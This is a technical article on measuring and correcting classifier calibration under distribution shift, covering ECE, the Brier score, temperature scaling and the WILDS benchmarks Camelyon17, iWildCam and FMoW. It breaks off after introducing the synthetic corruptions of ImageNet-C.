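# Camelyon17, iWildCam and FMoW: classifier calibration under real-world shifts and under synthetic corruptions

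## Background: confidence, calibration and changed data

An image classifier assigns a probability to each class on a fixed list, such as "tumour" and "no tumour". Calibration is how closely those probabilities match how often the classifier is right. Suppose a hospital's software labels a hundred tissue patches as tumour, each with probability 0.9. If about ninety of them contain tumour, the software is well calibrated at that level. If only seventy do, staff who rely on these probabilities will accept too many wrong labels without checking them.

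Developers usually check calibration on pictures from the same sources as the training pictures. In use, pictures come from new sources, such as a hospital with a different slide scanner or a camera trap in a different patch of forest. Researchers study the effect on confidence in two ways. Some test on data from sources absent from the training set, as with the tumour patches of Camelyon17, the camera-trap photographs of iWildCam and the satellite images of FMoW. Others use software to add noise or blur to ordinary test pictures. Both groups rely on the same few measures of calibration, each of which leaves something out.

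### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a neural network produces one number per class, called a logit, which can take any value. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$ and $K$ is the number of classes. For two classes with logits (2, 0), the exponentials are 7.39 and 1, so the probabilities are 7.39/8.39 = 0.88 and 0.12. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

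This arithmetic does not ensure that 88% of predictions made with confidence 0.88 are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define a classifier as perfectly calibrated if, for every $p$ between 0 and 1, a fraction $p$ of the predictions made with confidence $p$ are correct. The condition applies to groups of predictions because a single prediction is either right or wrong. A classifier is overconfident where its accuracy is below its confidence and underconfident where its accuracy is above it.

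Overconfidence has a fairly simple source in the training loss, which is usually the negative log-likelihood, the average of $-\ln p$ over the examples, where $p$ is the probability given to the true class. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly, it can lower this loss further only by raising its probabilities towards 1. Guo and colleagues (2017) observed this in a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the test error still fell from 29% to 27%, but the test loss rose because the network's probability estimates were getting worse. Newer designs do not all share this fault. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) cites later work in which recent models, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated.

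### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram shows miscalibration visually. The analyst sorts predictions into bins by confidence, often 15 bins of equal width, and plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. If calibration is perfect, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap between accuracy and confidence looks as serious in a nearly empty bin as in a full one.

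Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number and weights each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$M$ is the number of bins, $|B_m|$ the number of predictions in bin $m$, $n$ the total number of predictions, and acc and conf the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Take 100 predictions that fall into two bins:

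| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.65 | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11, which papers often write as 11%.

Because of the absolute value, ECE gives the size of the error and not its direction. Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, therefore drop the absolute value and report a signed ECE as well:

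$$\text{sECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)$$

The signed ECE is negative when overconfidence predominates and positive when underconfidence does. In the example it is −0.11. Without the absolute value, the bins add up to overall accuracy minus overall average confidence (here 0.72 − 0.83), so the signed ECE does not depend on the choice of bins. However, opposite errors cancel. If 32 of the 40 less confident predictions were right instead of 24, that bin would be underconfident by 0.15, and the signed ECE would shrink to −0.03 while the ordinary ECE would rise to 0.15. Seligmann and colleagues found such cancelling rare in practice, since most of their models erred in the same direction on nearly all predictions, but they report both.

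### What ECE leaves out

The same altered example shows why the choice of bins matters. If the analyst puts all 100 predictions into a single bin, average confidence is 0.83 and accuracy is 0.80. The ECE drops from 0.15 to 0.03 with the same predictions, because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out inside the bin. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, describe this as a general weakness of fixed bins. They add that neural networks tend to be so confident that the top one or two bins supply most of the score. Finer bins reduce the cancelling, and in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) using more bins revealed a higher error on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. But finer bins hold fewer pictures each, so their accuracies are noisier. In *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022), the measured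 error for single ImageNet classes, with 1,300 pictures each, varied enormously with the number of bins, and the plots gave no reason to prefer any particular number of bins.

Small samples also push ECE upwards. If a perfectly calibrated classifier makes ten predictions at confidence 0.9, exactly nine will be right only about 39% of the time. Otherwise the bin shows a gap, and because ECE uses absolute values, gaps in either direction increase it. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias using simulated classifiers with known calibration error. The upward bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. Detecting a true error of 2 percentage points took more than 10,000 samples, and with fewer than 500, only errors above 10 points could be detected reliably. Bins with equal numbers of predictions gave less biased estimates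 than equal-width bins, which remain the common practice.

These thresholds matter for data that come from many sources. iWildCam has about 203,000 photographs from 323 cameras, an average of about 630 each. An ECE pooled over the whole test set can be quite precise, but an ECE for one camera is often too noisy to be of much use.

ECE also ignores every class except the predicted one, although a doctor may care whether the second most likely diagnosis has a probability of 0.3 or 0.03. And it pools predictions of different classes together. Nixon and colleagues show that this can make a correction look much more effective than it is. They applied histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed in its bin on separate data, to an ImageNet classifier. ECE fell from 6.7% to 1.5%, but the error computed separately for each class and then averaged fell only from 22.4%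 to 18.1%.

Finally, a classifier can have a low ECE without being useful. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that a classifier can reach an ECE of zero by ignoring the picture and always outputting the overall class frequencies. For classifiers that do use the picture, *Calibration in One Go* (2026) reports that always outputting the mean confidence can beat proper correction methods on standard calibration metrics, even though the confidence then no longer distinguishes safe predictions from doubtful ones.

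### The Brier score

The Brier score avoids bins. It is the mean squared error between the predicted probabilities and the true labels, over all classes:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2$$

$N$ is the number of pictures, $p_{ik}$ is the probability given to class $k$ for picture $i$, and $y_{ik}$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. A lower Brier score is better. Lane gives this form. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (2023) leaves out the division by $K$, the number of classes, so Brier scores from different papers can differ by a factor of $K$.

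If the task has two classes, the Brier score for the 100 predictions in the table is 0.2065. This is the sum of what *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) calls a calibration term and a refinement term. The calibration term is the weighted average of the squared gaps, 0.6 × 0.15² + 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.0145. The refinement term, 0.192, is the score the classifier would get if its confidences were exactly 0.80 and 0.60, and it reflects how well the classifier separates likely successes from likely failures. Replacing every confidence with the overall accuracy, 0.72, makes ECE zero, as does correcting the confidences to 0.80 and 0.60. The Brier score is higher for the constant (0.202) than for the corrected pair (0.192) because the constant doesn't separate likely successes from likely failures.

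The Brier score combines accuracy and calibration, so when it rises on pictures from a new hospital, the cause may be lower accuracy, worse calibration or both. It also does not show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. On small test sets it is still safer than a binned measure, and Lane recommends reporting its square root next to any binned measure there. For most purposes a reader needs accuracy, ECE and the Brier score together, with the signed ECE to show whether confidence is too high or too low.

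### Temperature scaling

The most common correction changes a trained classifier's confidence with a single number. Temperature scaling divides all logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T=1$ the logits (2, 0) give a confidence of 0.88, as before. At $T=2$ they become (1, 0), and the confidence falls to 2.72/3.72 = 0.73. At $T=0.5$ they become (4, 0), and the confidence rises to 0.98. Dividing the logits by a positive number never changes which one is largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same.

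To choose $T$, the developer keeps the network's weights fixed and searches for the temperature that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on labelled pictures not used in training. If every prediction had logits of 2 and 0 and 73% of the predictions were right, the best temperature would be $T=2$. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) notes that overconfident networks typically need a temperature above 1. The search takes a fraction of a second. Guo and colleagues report that temperature scaling reduced ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% for the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100.

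That success depends on the training, held-out and test pictures all coming from the same distribution, an assumption Guo and colleagues state openly. The temperature is right for the pictures the developer fitted it on. Suppose a classifier has confidence 0.73 and accuracy 0.73 on patches from the old hospitals, and at a new hospital its logits stay the same while accuracy drops to 0.60. The old temperature leaves it overconfident by 13 percentage points, and nobody can refit the temperature without labels from the new hospital.

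### Changed data

A distribution shift is a difference between the data on which a developer trained a model and the data on which people test or use it. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *WILDS*, the work that introduced the collection to which Camelyon17, iWildCam and FMoW belong, describe such shifts through domains. A domain is one source of data: a hospital, a camera trap, or a region and year. Each domain $d$ has its own distribution $P_d$ of pictures and labels, and the training data are a mixture of them:

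$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_{d} q_d^{\text{train}} P_d$$

The weight $q_d^{\text{train}}$ is the share of the training data that comes from domain $d$. The test data are a mixture of the same form with different weights. Some test domains may have a training weight of zero, such as a hospital that contributed no training data. If the domains are the same and only their shares differ, a region that was rare in training may be common in the test data. Either change can alter how common each class is, which is called label shift.

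In-distribution (ID) test data come from the same sources as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) test data come from changed sources. Some papers use OOD differently. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) use it for images unrelated to the task, such as photographs of textures shown to an X-ray classifier, and call data from changed sources "shifted".

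A classifier can lose accuracy on OOD data and stay calibrated on average if its confidence falls by the same amount. Calibration can also differ between classifiers with nearly the same accuracy. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained the same type of network on iWildCam once in the ordinary way and once with label smoothing, which lowers the training target for the true class slightly below 1 and spreads the remainder over all classes. On photographs from cameras outside the training set, accuracy was 77.5% with ordinary training and 77.4% with label smoothing, but ECE was 15.0% and 8.6%. A ranking by accuracy alone would not show that the ordinarily trained network's confidence is much further from its accuracy.

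## The three benchmarks and the errors of their baseline models

Camelyon17, iWildCam and FMoW are three of the ten datasets in WILDS. Koh and colleagues built them by re-splitting existing collections so that the test images come from hospitals, cameras or years absent from the training images. They then trained a standard network on each dataset with empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which minimises the average loss over all training images and ignores which domain each one came from. Larger pretrained networks have since improved on these 2021 baseline scores, but researchers still use the splits. A calibration error measured on these splits is hard to interpret without knowing how far accuracy falls and why.

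### How the datasets got into WILDS

A dataset had to meet three conditions. The shift between training and test data had to substantially lower a standard model's performance. The split and the score had to resemble a real use of such a model, and Koh and colleagues chose them with specialists in each field. The problem also had to look solvable, so the training data had to come from several domains, with each image labeled by domain, to let a training method learn from the differences between the domains.

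Because of the first condition, WILDS is not a representative sample of real shifts. WILDS examined other datasets and left out those where performance fell only a little, including several ways of dividing Amazon and Yelp reviews. It also left out records of police stops in New York, for a different reason. A model that predicted whether a stopped pedestrian had a weapon did much worse for some racial groups and locations, but training it specifically on those groups or locations did not reduce the disparities. A shift could not explain them, and they probably came from noisier records. The three image datasets can therefore show what happens to a classifier's confidence when a change of source lowers its accuracy, but not how often a new hospital or camera has that effect.

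In Camelyon17 and iWildCam, no test domain appears in the training data, a setting called domain generalisation. FMoW tests models on new years but on regions seen in training, and its official score depends on the region where the model does worst.

| | Camelyon17 | iWildCam | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | Patch of a tissue slide | Camera-trap photograph | Satellite image |
| Classes | 2 | 182 | 62 |
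| Domains | 5 hospitals | 323 cameras | Years and 5 world regions |
| Training set | 302,436 patches, 3 hospitals | 129,809 photographs, 243 cameras | 76,863 images, before 2013 |
| OOD validation set | 34,904 patches, fourth hospital | 14,961 photographs, 32 cameras | 19,915 images, 2013 to 2016 |
| OOD test set | 85,054 patches, fifth hospital | 42,791 photographs, 48 cameras | 22,108 images, from 2016 |
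| Official score | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Worst-region accuracy |

The OOD validation set was used to choose the training settings and when to stop training. Each dataset also has held-out ID images from the same hospitals, cameras or years as the training set.

### Separating the shift from harder pictures

The difference between a model's scores on held-out pictures from the old sources and on pictures from the new ones can misstate the damage done by a shift, because one test set may be harder than the other. Koh and colleagues illustrate the problem with another WILDS task, finding wheat heads in photographs of fields, where the training fields are in Europe and the test fields are in North America. Wheat heads are harder to pick out where the wheat grows more densely, so even a model trained on local photographs would score lower there.

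Let $A_{\text{old}\to\text{new}}$ be the accuracy of a model trained on the old sources and tested on the new ones, and likewise for the other combinations. The measured drop then splits into two parts:

$$A_{\text{old}\to\text{old}} - A_{\text{old}\to\text{new}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{old}\to\text{old}} - A_{\text{new}\to\text{new}})}_{\text{difference in difficulty}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{new}\to\text{new}} - A_{\text{old}\to\text{new}})}_{\text{effect of the shift}}$$

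Suppose a tumour classifier is right on 95% of patches from the old hospitals and 75% from a new one, a drop of 20 points. If a classifier trained at the new hospital reaches only 80% there, the shift accounts for 5 of those points, and the other 15 arise because the new hospital's patches are harder to classify. The 5-point difference compares two classifiers on the same test patches, so only the training data changes. This is why the in-distribution (ID) score should come from the test domains.

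Measuring $A_{\text{new}\to\text{new}}$ fairly takes as many labelled pictures from the new sources as the original training set holds, and none of the WILDS datasets has that many to spare. A practical substitute is the mixed-to-test comparison, in which the experimenter adds some labelled pictures from the test domains to the training set, retrains the network, and tests it on the remaining test pictures. If accuracy recovers, the original network did worse because its training set lacked pictures from those domains. The comparison tends to understate the effect of the shift, because the retrained network has to fit the old and new sources at once and sees relatively few pictures from the new ones. A large recovery is therefore good evidence that the shift lowered accuracy, but a small one is inconclusive.

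If a model's confidence does not fall along with its accuracy, the images may be unfamiliar or just harder to classify. We can't tell which by comparing the expected calibration error (ECE) on two test sets.

### Camelyon17: tumour patches from a fifth hospital

The Camelyon17 images come from 50 slides of lymph-node tissue, ten from each of five hospitals in the Netherlands, prepared to look for breast cancer that had spread. Pathologists had outlined the tumours by hand. Koh and colleagues cut the slides into patches of 96 by 96 pixels. A patch counts as tumour if at least one pixel in its central 32-by-32 square lies inside an outline, so the classifier sees the surrounding tissue but has to judge only the middle. They balanced each split so that half the patches contain tumour, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time. They used the hospital whose patches looked most different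 from the rest as the test hospital.

The Camelyon17 baseline was a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network with 121 layers, trained from scratch ten times with different random seeds. Its average accuracy was 93.2% on in-distribution patches, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth.

The ID figure overstates how well the network performs on unfamiliar slides. The ID patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, and the cutting window moved 32 pixels at a time, so neighbouring patches share two thirds of their area. An ID patch can therefore show much the same tissue as a training patch. The drop of 22.9 points reflects both the change to unfamiliar slides and the change of hospital.

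In a cleaner test, Koh and colleagues moved one randomly chosen slide, with about 6% of the test patches, from the fifth hospital into the training set and tested on the other nine slides. Average accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. Training on a single slide from the hospital therefore removes at least half of the original drop, so the patches there cannot be impossibly hard. Moving more slides might well raise accuracy further, but too few test patches would then remain for a reliable score.

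The results also vary a great deal between runs. Across the ten seeds, the standard deviation was 6.4 points at the fifth hospital, about twice the 3.1 points at the fourth. Part of the difference arises because training stopped at the epoch with the best accuracy at the fourth hospital, which reduces the variation between runs only there. Networks that perform almost equally well at one new hospital can perform very differently at the next, and nothing in the training or validation data shows which will do well.

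This variation between seeds limits what small experiments on Camelyon17 can establish. An average over three seeds has a standard error of 6.4/√3, or 3.7 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 5.2 points. Two equally good methods would differ by 5 points or more about a third of the time. The variation also affects calibration, because signed ECE is accuracy minus average confidence. If confidence stays the same from seed to seed, signed ECE changes by as much as accuracy does. Koh and colleagues ask for ten seeds from anyone who submits Camelyon17 results to the public leaderboard, compared with three for most of the other datasets.

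The choice of validation set also affects the gap between ID patches and the fifth hospital. With settings chosen on ID patches instead of the fourth hospital, the same type of network averaged 98.7% on ID patches, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 65.8% at the fifth hospital. The gap grew from 22.9 to 32.9 points, although the data had not changed.

The drop itself is not a quirk of the 2021 runs. Seligmann and colleagues reproduced it two years later with a different network.

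### Staining and batch normalisation

Laboratories dye tissue to make its structure visible under a microscope, and the colours differ between hospitals. Earlier work on similar slides had identified staining as the main difference between hospitals. Specialised methods either vary the colours of the training patches at random or convert all patches to a standard colouring. On a variant of this dataset, random colour changes closed the performance gap between old and new hospitals. Koh and colleagues kept colour-specific methods on a separate leaderboard because they wanted to test whether a general method could learn to handle staining differences by training on differently stained slides from three hospitals.

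A difference in colour need not ruin a classifier, and much of the damage here happens in one particular step. Batch normalisation, which many image networks use, keeps the numbers passing between layers in a steady range. A layer computes many filtered versions of the picture, or channels. For each channel, batch normalisation subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation:

$$\hat{a} = \gamma\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

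Here $a$ is a value in the channel, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the channel's mean and variance, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and the network learns the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$. During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ come from the current batch of images. At test time, the network normally uses running averages saved from training.

Chattopadhyay (2022), in *FUSION*, treats the staining problem as a mismatch between these saved statistics and the new hospital's own. Suppose a channel that responds to purple dye has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 at the training hospitals, and a new hospital stains more heavily, raising the mean to 4. With the saved statistics, the normalised values centre on 2 instead of 0 (ignoring $\gamma$ and $\beta$), so the next layer receives values for ordinary patches that only unusually dark patches produced during training.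 With the new hospital's own mean, the values centre on 0 again. Chattopadhyay's method blends the two sets of statistics, with a weight from 0 (only the saved ones) to 1 (only the new ones).

Seligmann and colleagues tested the explanation on their own, smaller network, a ResNet-20, by normalising each test batch with its own statistics. The gap between old and new hospitals and the large differences between seeds disappeared, and calibration at the test hospital improved. They concluded that much of the drop came from batch normalisation and left Camelyon17 out of their main comparison.

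Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, obtained a similar result with one of the original DenseNet-121 networks. They re-estimated its batch statistics on unlabelled patches from each test set. They also tried two forms of self-learning, in which a network trains on its own predictions for unlabelled images. Entropy minimisation pushes the predicted probabilities closer to 0 or 1, and robust pseudo-labelling uses the predicted classes as labels, with a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels.

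| Treatment | Training hospitals | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 88.7% | 63.1% |
| New batch statistics | 97.8% | 90.9% | 88.0% |
| Entropy minimisation | 97.6% | 92.7% | 91.6% |
| Robust pseudo-labelling | 97.6% | 93.0% | 91.0% |

New statistics raised accuracy by 24.9 points at the fifth hospital, but they also raised it by 16.4 points on patches from the training hospitals (first column), where there was no change of hospital to correct. The saved statistics were poor even for the hospitals they came from, possibly because training stopped when accuracy peaked at the fourth hospital, regardless of how well the network performed on the first three. So part of the error at the fifth hospital came from a defect in the trained network, which a change of stain made worse. After the correction, a gap of 9.8 points remained between the training hospitals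 and the fifth, whereas Seligmann and colleagues, who used a different network, found no gap.

Two groups studying calibration can therefore report very different errors on the same patches if one network relies on saved statistics and the other does not, or has no batch normalisation at all. The correction also needs a batch of patches from the new hospital. In these experiments half of the patches contained tumour, as in training. On a real slide, where tumour may be rare, the batch statistics would shift for reasons unrelated to stain.

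Self-learning also risks making a model overconfident, because entropy minimisation rewards higher confidence whether or not the predictions are right. Rusak and colleagues found that both forms of self-learning raised the ECE of a standard network from 2.3% to 10.6% on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage. They did not report the ECE on Camelyon17, so the accuracies above 91% in the table are not evidence that the models' confidence is reliable.

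None of these treatments helped on FMoW. New batch statistics lowered average accuracy in the test years from 52.9% to 51.8%, and self-learning left it at about 52%. First trials on iWildCam showed no improvement either. Rusak and colleagues suspect the cause is the mixture of domains, because one set of statistics can correct for one hospital's stain but not for dozens of cameras at once. Of the three benchmarks, only Camelyon17 has a single change that affects every test picture in much the same way, and in this respect it is the closest to a synthetic corruption.

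### iWildCam: familiar animals at unfamiliar cameras

Camera traps take a short burst of photographs when something warm or moving passes. The iWildCam photographs come from the Wildlife Conservation Society's cameras in several countries. About a third of them show no animal and are labelled "empty", one of the 182 classes. The next most common classes are the ocellated turkey, with 8%, and the great curassow, with 6%. Most species are far rarer. The number of photographs per camera also varies widely, from 1 to 8,494, with a median of 194. Koh and colleagues assigned whole cameras at random to the training, OOD validation and OOD test sets. The ID photographs come from the training cameras on days not used for training, and all frames of a burst stay in the same set.

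The official score is macro F1. For class $k$, F1 combines the photographs that the classifier labels correctly as $k$ (true positives, TP), those it wrongly labels as $k$ (false positives, FP) and those of class $k$ that it misses (false negatives, FN):

$$F1_k = \frac{2\,\text{TP}_k}{2\,\text{TP}_k + \text{FP}_k + \text{FN}_k}$$

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare cat counts as much as the empty frames. Conservationists usually care most about the rare species. If a test set has 1,000 photographs in ten classes, and ten of them show the cat, a classifier that goes from recognising all ten to missing them all loses only 1 percentage point of accuracy. Its F1 for the cat falls from 1 to 0, which lowers macro F1 by about 10 points.

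The baseline was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and the scores are averages over three seeds:

| Photographs | Macro F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ID validation | 48.8 | 82.5% |
| ID test | 47.0 | 75.7% |
| OOD validation | 37.4 | 62.7% |
| OOD test | 31.0 | 71.6% |

Between the two test sets, macro F1 fell by 16.0 points and accuracy by only 4.1. The network's performance dropped far more on rare species than on the common classes that dominate accuracy. Koh and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate particular species with particular places. Photographs from one camera share a background, and each camera photographs a different mix of animals, so vegetation or lighting can serve as a clue to the species. The clue is useless at a new camera. Relying on it would do most harm to species that only a few training cameras had photographed, although the 2021 experiments did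 not test this directly. Giving every class equal weight in training produced a macro F1 of 26.2 on the OOD test set, lower than with ordinary training.

Koh and colleagues did not run a mixed-to-test comparison for iWildCam, reasoning that with hundreds of cameras distributed at random, training and test cameras should be about equally difficult. The table gives some reason to doubt this. Accuracy differs by 8.9 points between the two OOD sets, although cameras were assigned to them at random, and by 6.8 points between the two ID sets, which share the same cameras. Both differences exceed the 4.1-point drop in accuracy from ID test to OOD test, so that drop could easily be an accident of the split. The 16-point drop in macro F1 is more credible as an effect of new cameras, because it is much larger than the 6.4-point difference between the two OOD sets. Koh and colleagues recommend a mixed-to-test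 comparison as future work.

Differences in the class mix explain part of the variation in accuracy. The cameras in the OOD validation set happened to produce fewer empty frames. For example, a classifier that is right on 90% of empty frames and 60% of animals would have an accuracy of 70.5% if 35% of frames were empty, but 64.5% if 15% were. Calibration can change too. If the classifier's average confidence were 90% on empty frames and 75% on animals, the same change in class mix would move its signed ECE from about −10% to about −13%.

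ECE, like accuracy but unlike macro F1, gives every photograph the same weight. If the classifier were wrong with complete confidence on all 20 photographs of a species, they would add at most about 0.05 percentage points to the ECE on the OOD test set, which has 42,791 photographs. A low ECE on iWildCam is therefore compatible with confident mistakes on the rare species, where macro F1 shows the largest losses. Published calibration errors for iWildCam, such as the 15.0% and 8.6% that Zhang and colleagues measured for two ways of training, mostly reflect empty frames and common animals. A separate error for each class would give rare species more weight, but an error estimated from only 20 photographs would be too noisy to trust.

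### FMoW: later years and one failing region

FMoW (Functional Map of the World) is a collection of satellite images from more than 200 countries. The task is to classify the use of a building or piece of land into one of 62 categories, such as shopping mall, road bridge or single-unit residential. The network trains on images from before 2013 and is tested on images from 2016 to 2018. Both periods include all five regions (Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania), with the fewest images from Africa and Oceania. The training, validation and test sets share no locations, so the network cannot classify a test image by recognising a place from the training images.

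The baseline was again a DenseNet-121, this time pretrained on ImageNet, with three seeds. Average accuracy fell moderately, from 59.7% on the earlier years to 53.0% on the later ones, and to 48.1% on images from 2017 alone. By region the picture is different:

| Region | Before 2013 | From 2016 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% | −2.8 |
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% | −3.5 |
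| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% | −5.7 |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% | −10.8 |
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% | −36.8 |

Africa was among the two regions with the highest accuracy in the earlier years, but had by far the lowest in the later years. A check for regional disparities on held-out images from the training period would therefore have found no problem with Africa. The official worst-region score dropped by 26.0 points, from 58.3% to 32.3%. Accuracy within Africa fell by more than that, because a different region was the worst one before 2013.

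In the mixed-to-test comparison, Koh and colleagues kept the training set the same size but took half of it from 2013 to 2018. Worst-region accuracy in the test years rose from 32.3% to 48.6%, and average accuracy rose from 53.0% to 57.4%. The retrained network's average accuracy on the earlier years fell by less than a point. Training on recent images therefore recovered about 16 of the 26 points lost in the worst region. The rest of the loss may reflect harder images, or a training set that still had few recent African images.

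The cause of the large drop in accuracy on African images is unclear. Koh and colleagues attribute part of it to label shift, since Africa has fewer recreational facilities and many more single-unit homes than the other regions. Label shift between regions cannot explain the whole drop, because the network classified African images from before 2013 well. They found no comparably large change in the class mix between the earlier and later images overall, but Africa contributes so few images that a change there might not show in the pooled figures. Scarce training data is not a sufficient explanation either, as the results for Oceania show. A new satellite sensor came into service in 2014, but accuracy declined gradually over the years, with no sharp drop when the sensor was introduced. Koh and colleagues suggest that African infrastructure may have changed faster than elsewhere and may have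 less in common with the regions that supply most of the training data.

An average calibration score can hide a failure of this kind. Suppose the network's average confidence in the later years were 53% in every region, equal to its overall accuracy. Its signed ECE over the whole test set would be zero, even though it would be overconfident by about 21 points in Africa and slightly underconfident in the other four regions. Only a regional calibration measurement can show whether real networks lower their confidence on recent African images, and it would have to rely on the small African share of the test set.

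### Training methods that use the domains

WILDS records the domain of every training picture so that training methods can use it. In 2021 Koh and colleagues tested three well-known methods that do so. CORAL adds a penalty when the features in the network's last layer have different means or covariances in different domains. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the loss on whichever training domain currently has the highest loss, instead of the average loss. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is designed to learn features for which the same final classifier is the best choice in every domain.

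| Method | Camelyon17, accuracy | iWildCam, macro F1 | FMoW, worst-region accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.3% (6.4) | 31.0 (1.3) | 32.3% (1.3) |
| CORAL | 59.5% (7.7) | 32.8 (0.1) | 31.7% (1.2) |
| Group DRO | 68.4% (7.3) | 23.9 (2.1) | 30.8% (0.8) |
| IRM | 64.2% (8.1) | 15.1 (4.9) | 30.0% (1.4) |

The numbers in parentheses are standard deviations between runs. Only CORAL on iWildCam did better than ordinary training, by 1.8 points with three seeds each. On Camelyon17, CORAL was slightly better than ordinary training at the fourth hospital (86.2% against 84.9%) but almost 11 points worse at the fifth. The methods helped on one WILDS dataset, a set of online comments where the difficulty comes from under-represented groups rather than new domains.

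On Camelyon17 and FMoW, the weakest penalty in the search gave the best validation results for both CORAL and IRM. This was the setting closest to ordinary training.

IRM deserves a closer look because its usual form has a direct link to calibration. The original idea requires solving one optimisation problem inside another, so practitioners use a simpler version:

$$\min_{\varphi} \sum_{e} \Bigl( L_e(\varphi) + \lambda\,\bigl|\nabla_{w|w=1}\, L_e(w\cdot\varphi)\bigr|^2 \Bigr)$$

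$L_e$ is the average loss in training domain $e$, $\varphi$ is the network's logits, $\lambda$ is the penalty's strength, and $w$ is a scalar that multiplies the logits. The penalty is zero if, in every domain, moving $w$ slightly away from 1 would not lower the loss. Multiplying the logits by $w$ means dividing them by a temperature of $1/w$, so the penalty is zero exactly when temperature scaling, fitted separately at each training hospital, would not change the network.

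*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why this version so often fails to beat ordinary training. The first is that the simplification admits solutions that the original idea would exclude. In the paper's example, the label is +1 or −1 and there are two features. The first feature agrees with the label 90% of the time in both training domains. The second agrees 89% of the time in one domain and 60% in the other, so the intended solution ignores it as unreliable. But another predictor also satisfies the simplified penalty and has a lower training loss, so training selects that one instead. More data would not help, because the problem is in the objective.

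Their second reason is that the two parts of the objective conflict. A training step that lowers the average loss often raises the penalty, and vice versa. The penalty has little effect when $\lambda$ is small, and the network fails to learn useful patterns when it is large. The right value, if one exists, takes a lot of tuning to find. Chen and colleagues add a third term, the variance of the loss between domains, which rules out the unwanted solution in their example, and they let the optimiser adjust the weights of the terms during training. They report that IRM then performed well on six WILDS datasets. The poor IRM scores of 2021 are therefore evidence against one simplified objective and the way people tuned it, but weaker evidence against using domain records in training at all.

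## How synthetic corruptions are made and how natural shifts differ from them

To test a classifier on synthetic corruptions, a researcher uses software to add noise, blur or fog to labelled test images, then runs the classifier again. The edited test set can be ready in an afternoon, whereas collecting and labelling tissue slides from another hospital is slow and expensive. The first large study of calibration under shift used images edited in this way. However, a new hospital or camera can change several things that editing does not, and some of them directly affect whether predictions made with 0.9 confidence are still correct 90% of the time.

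### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

The standard collection is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made from the ImageNet validation photographs. They programmed 15 corruptions:

| Group | Corruptions | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the graininess of light itself, bit errors |
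| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, a frosted window, a camera moving quickly or towards the object |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Precipitation, ice on the lens, fog, daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting, stretched image regions, enlarged small images, compression |

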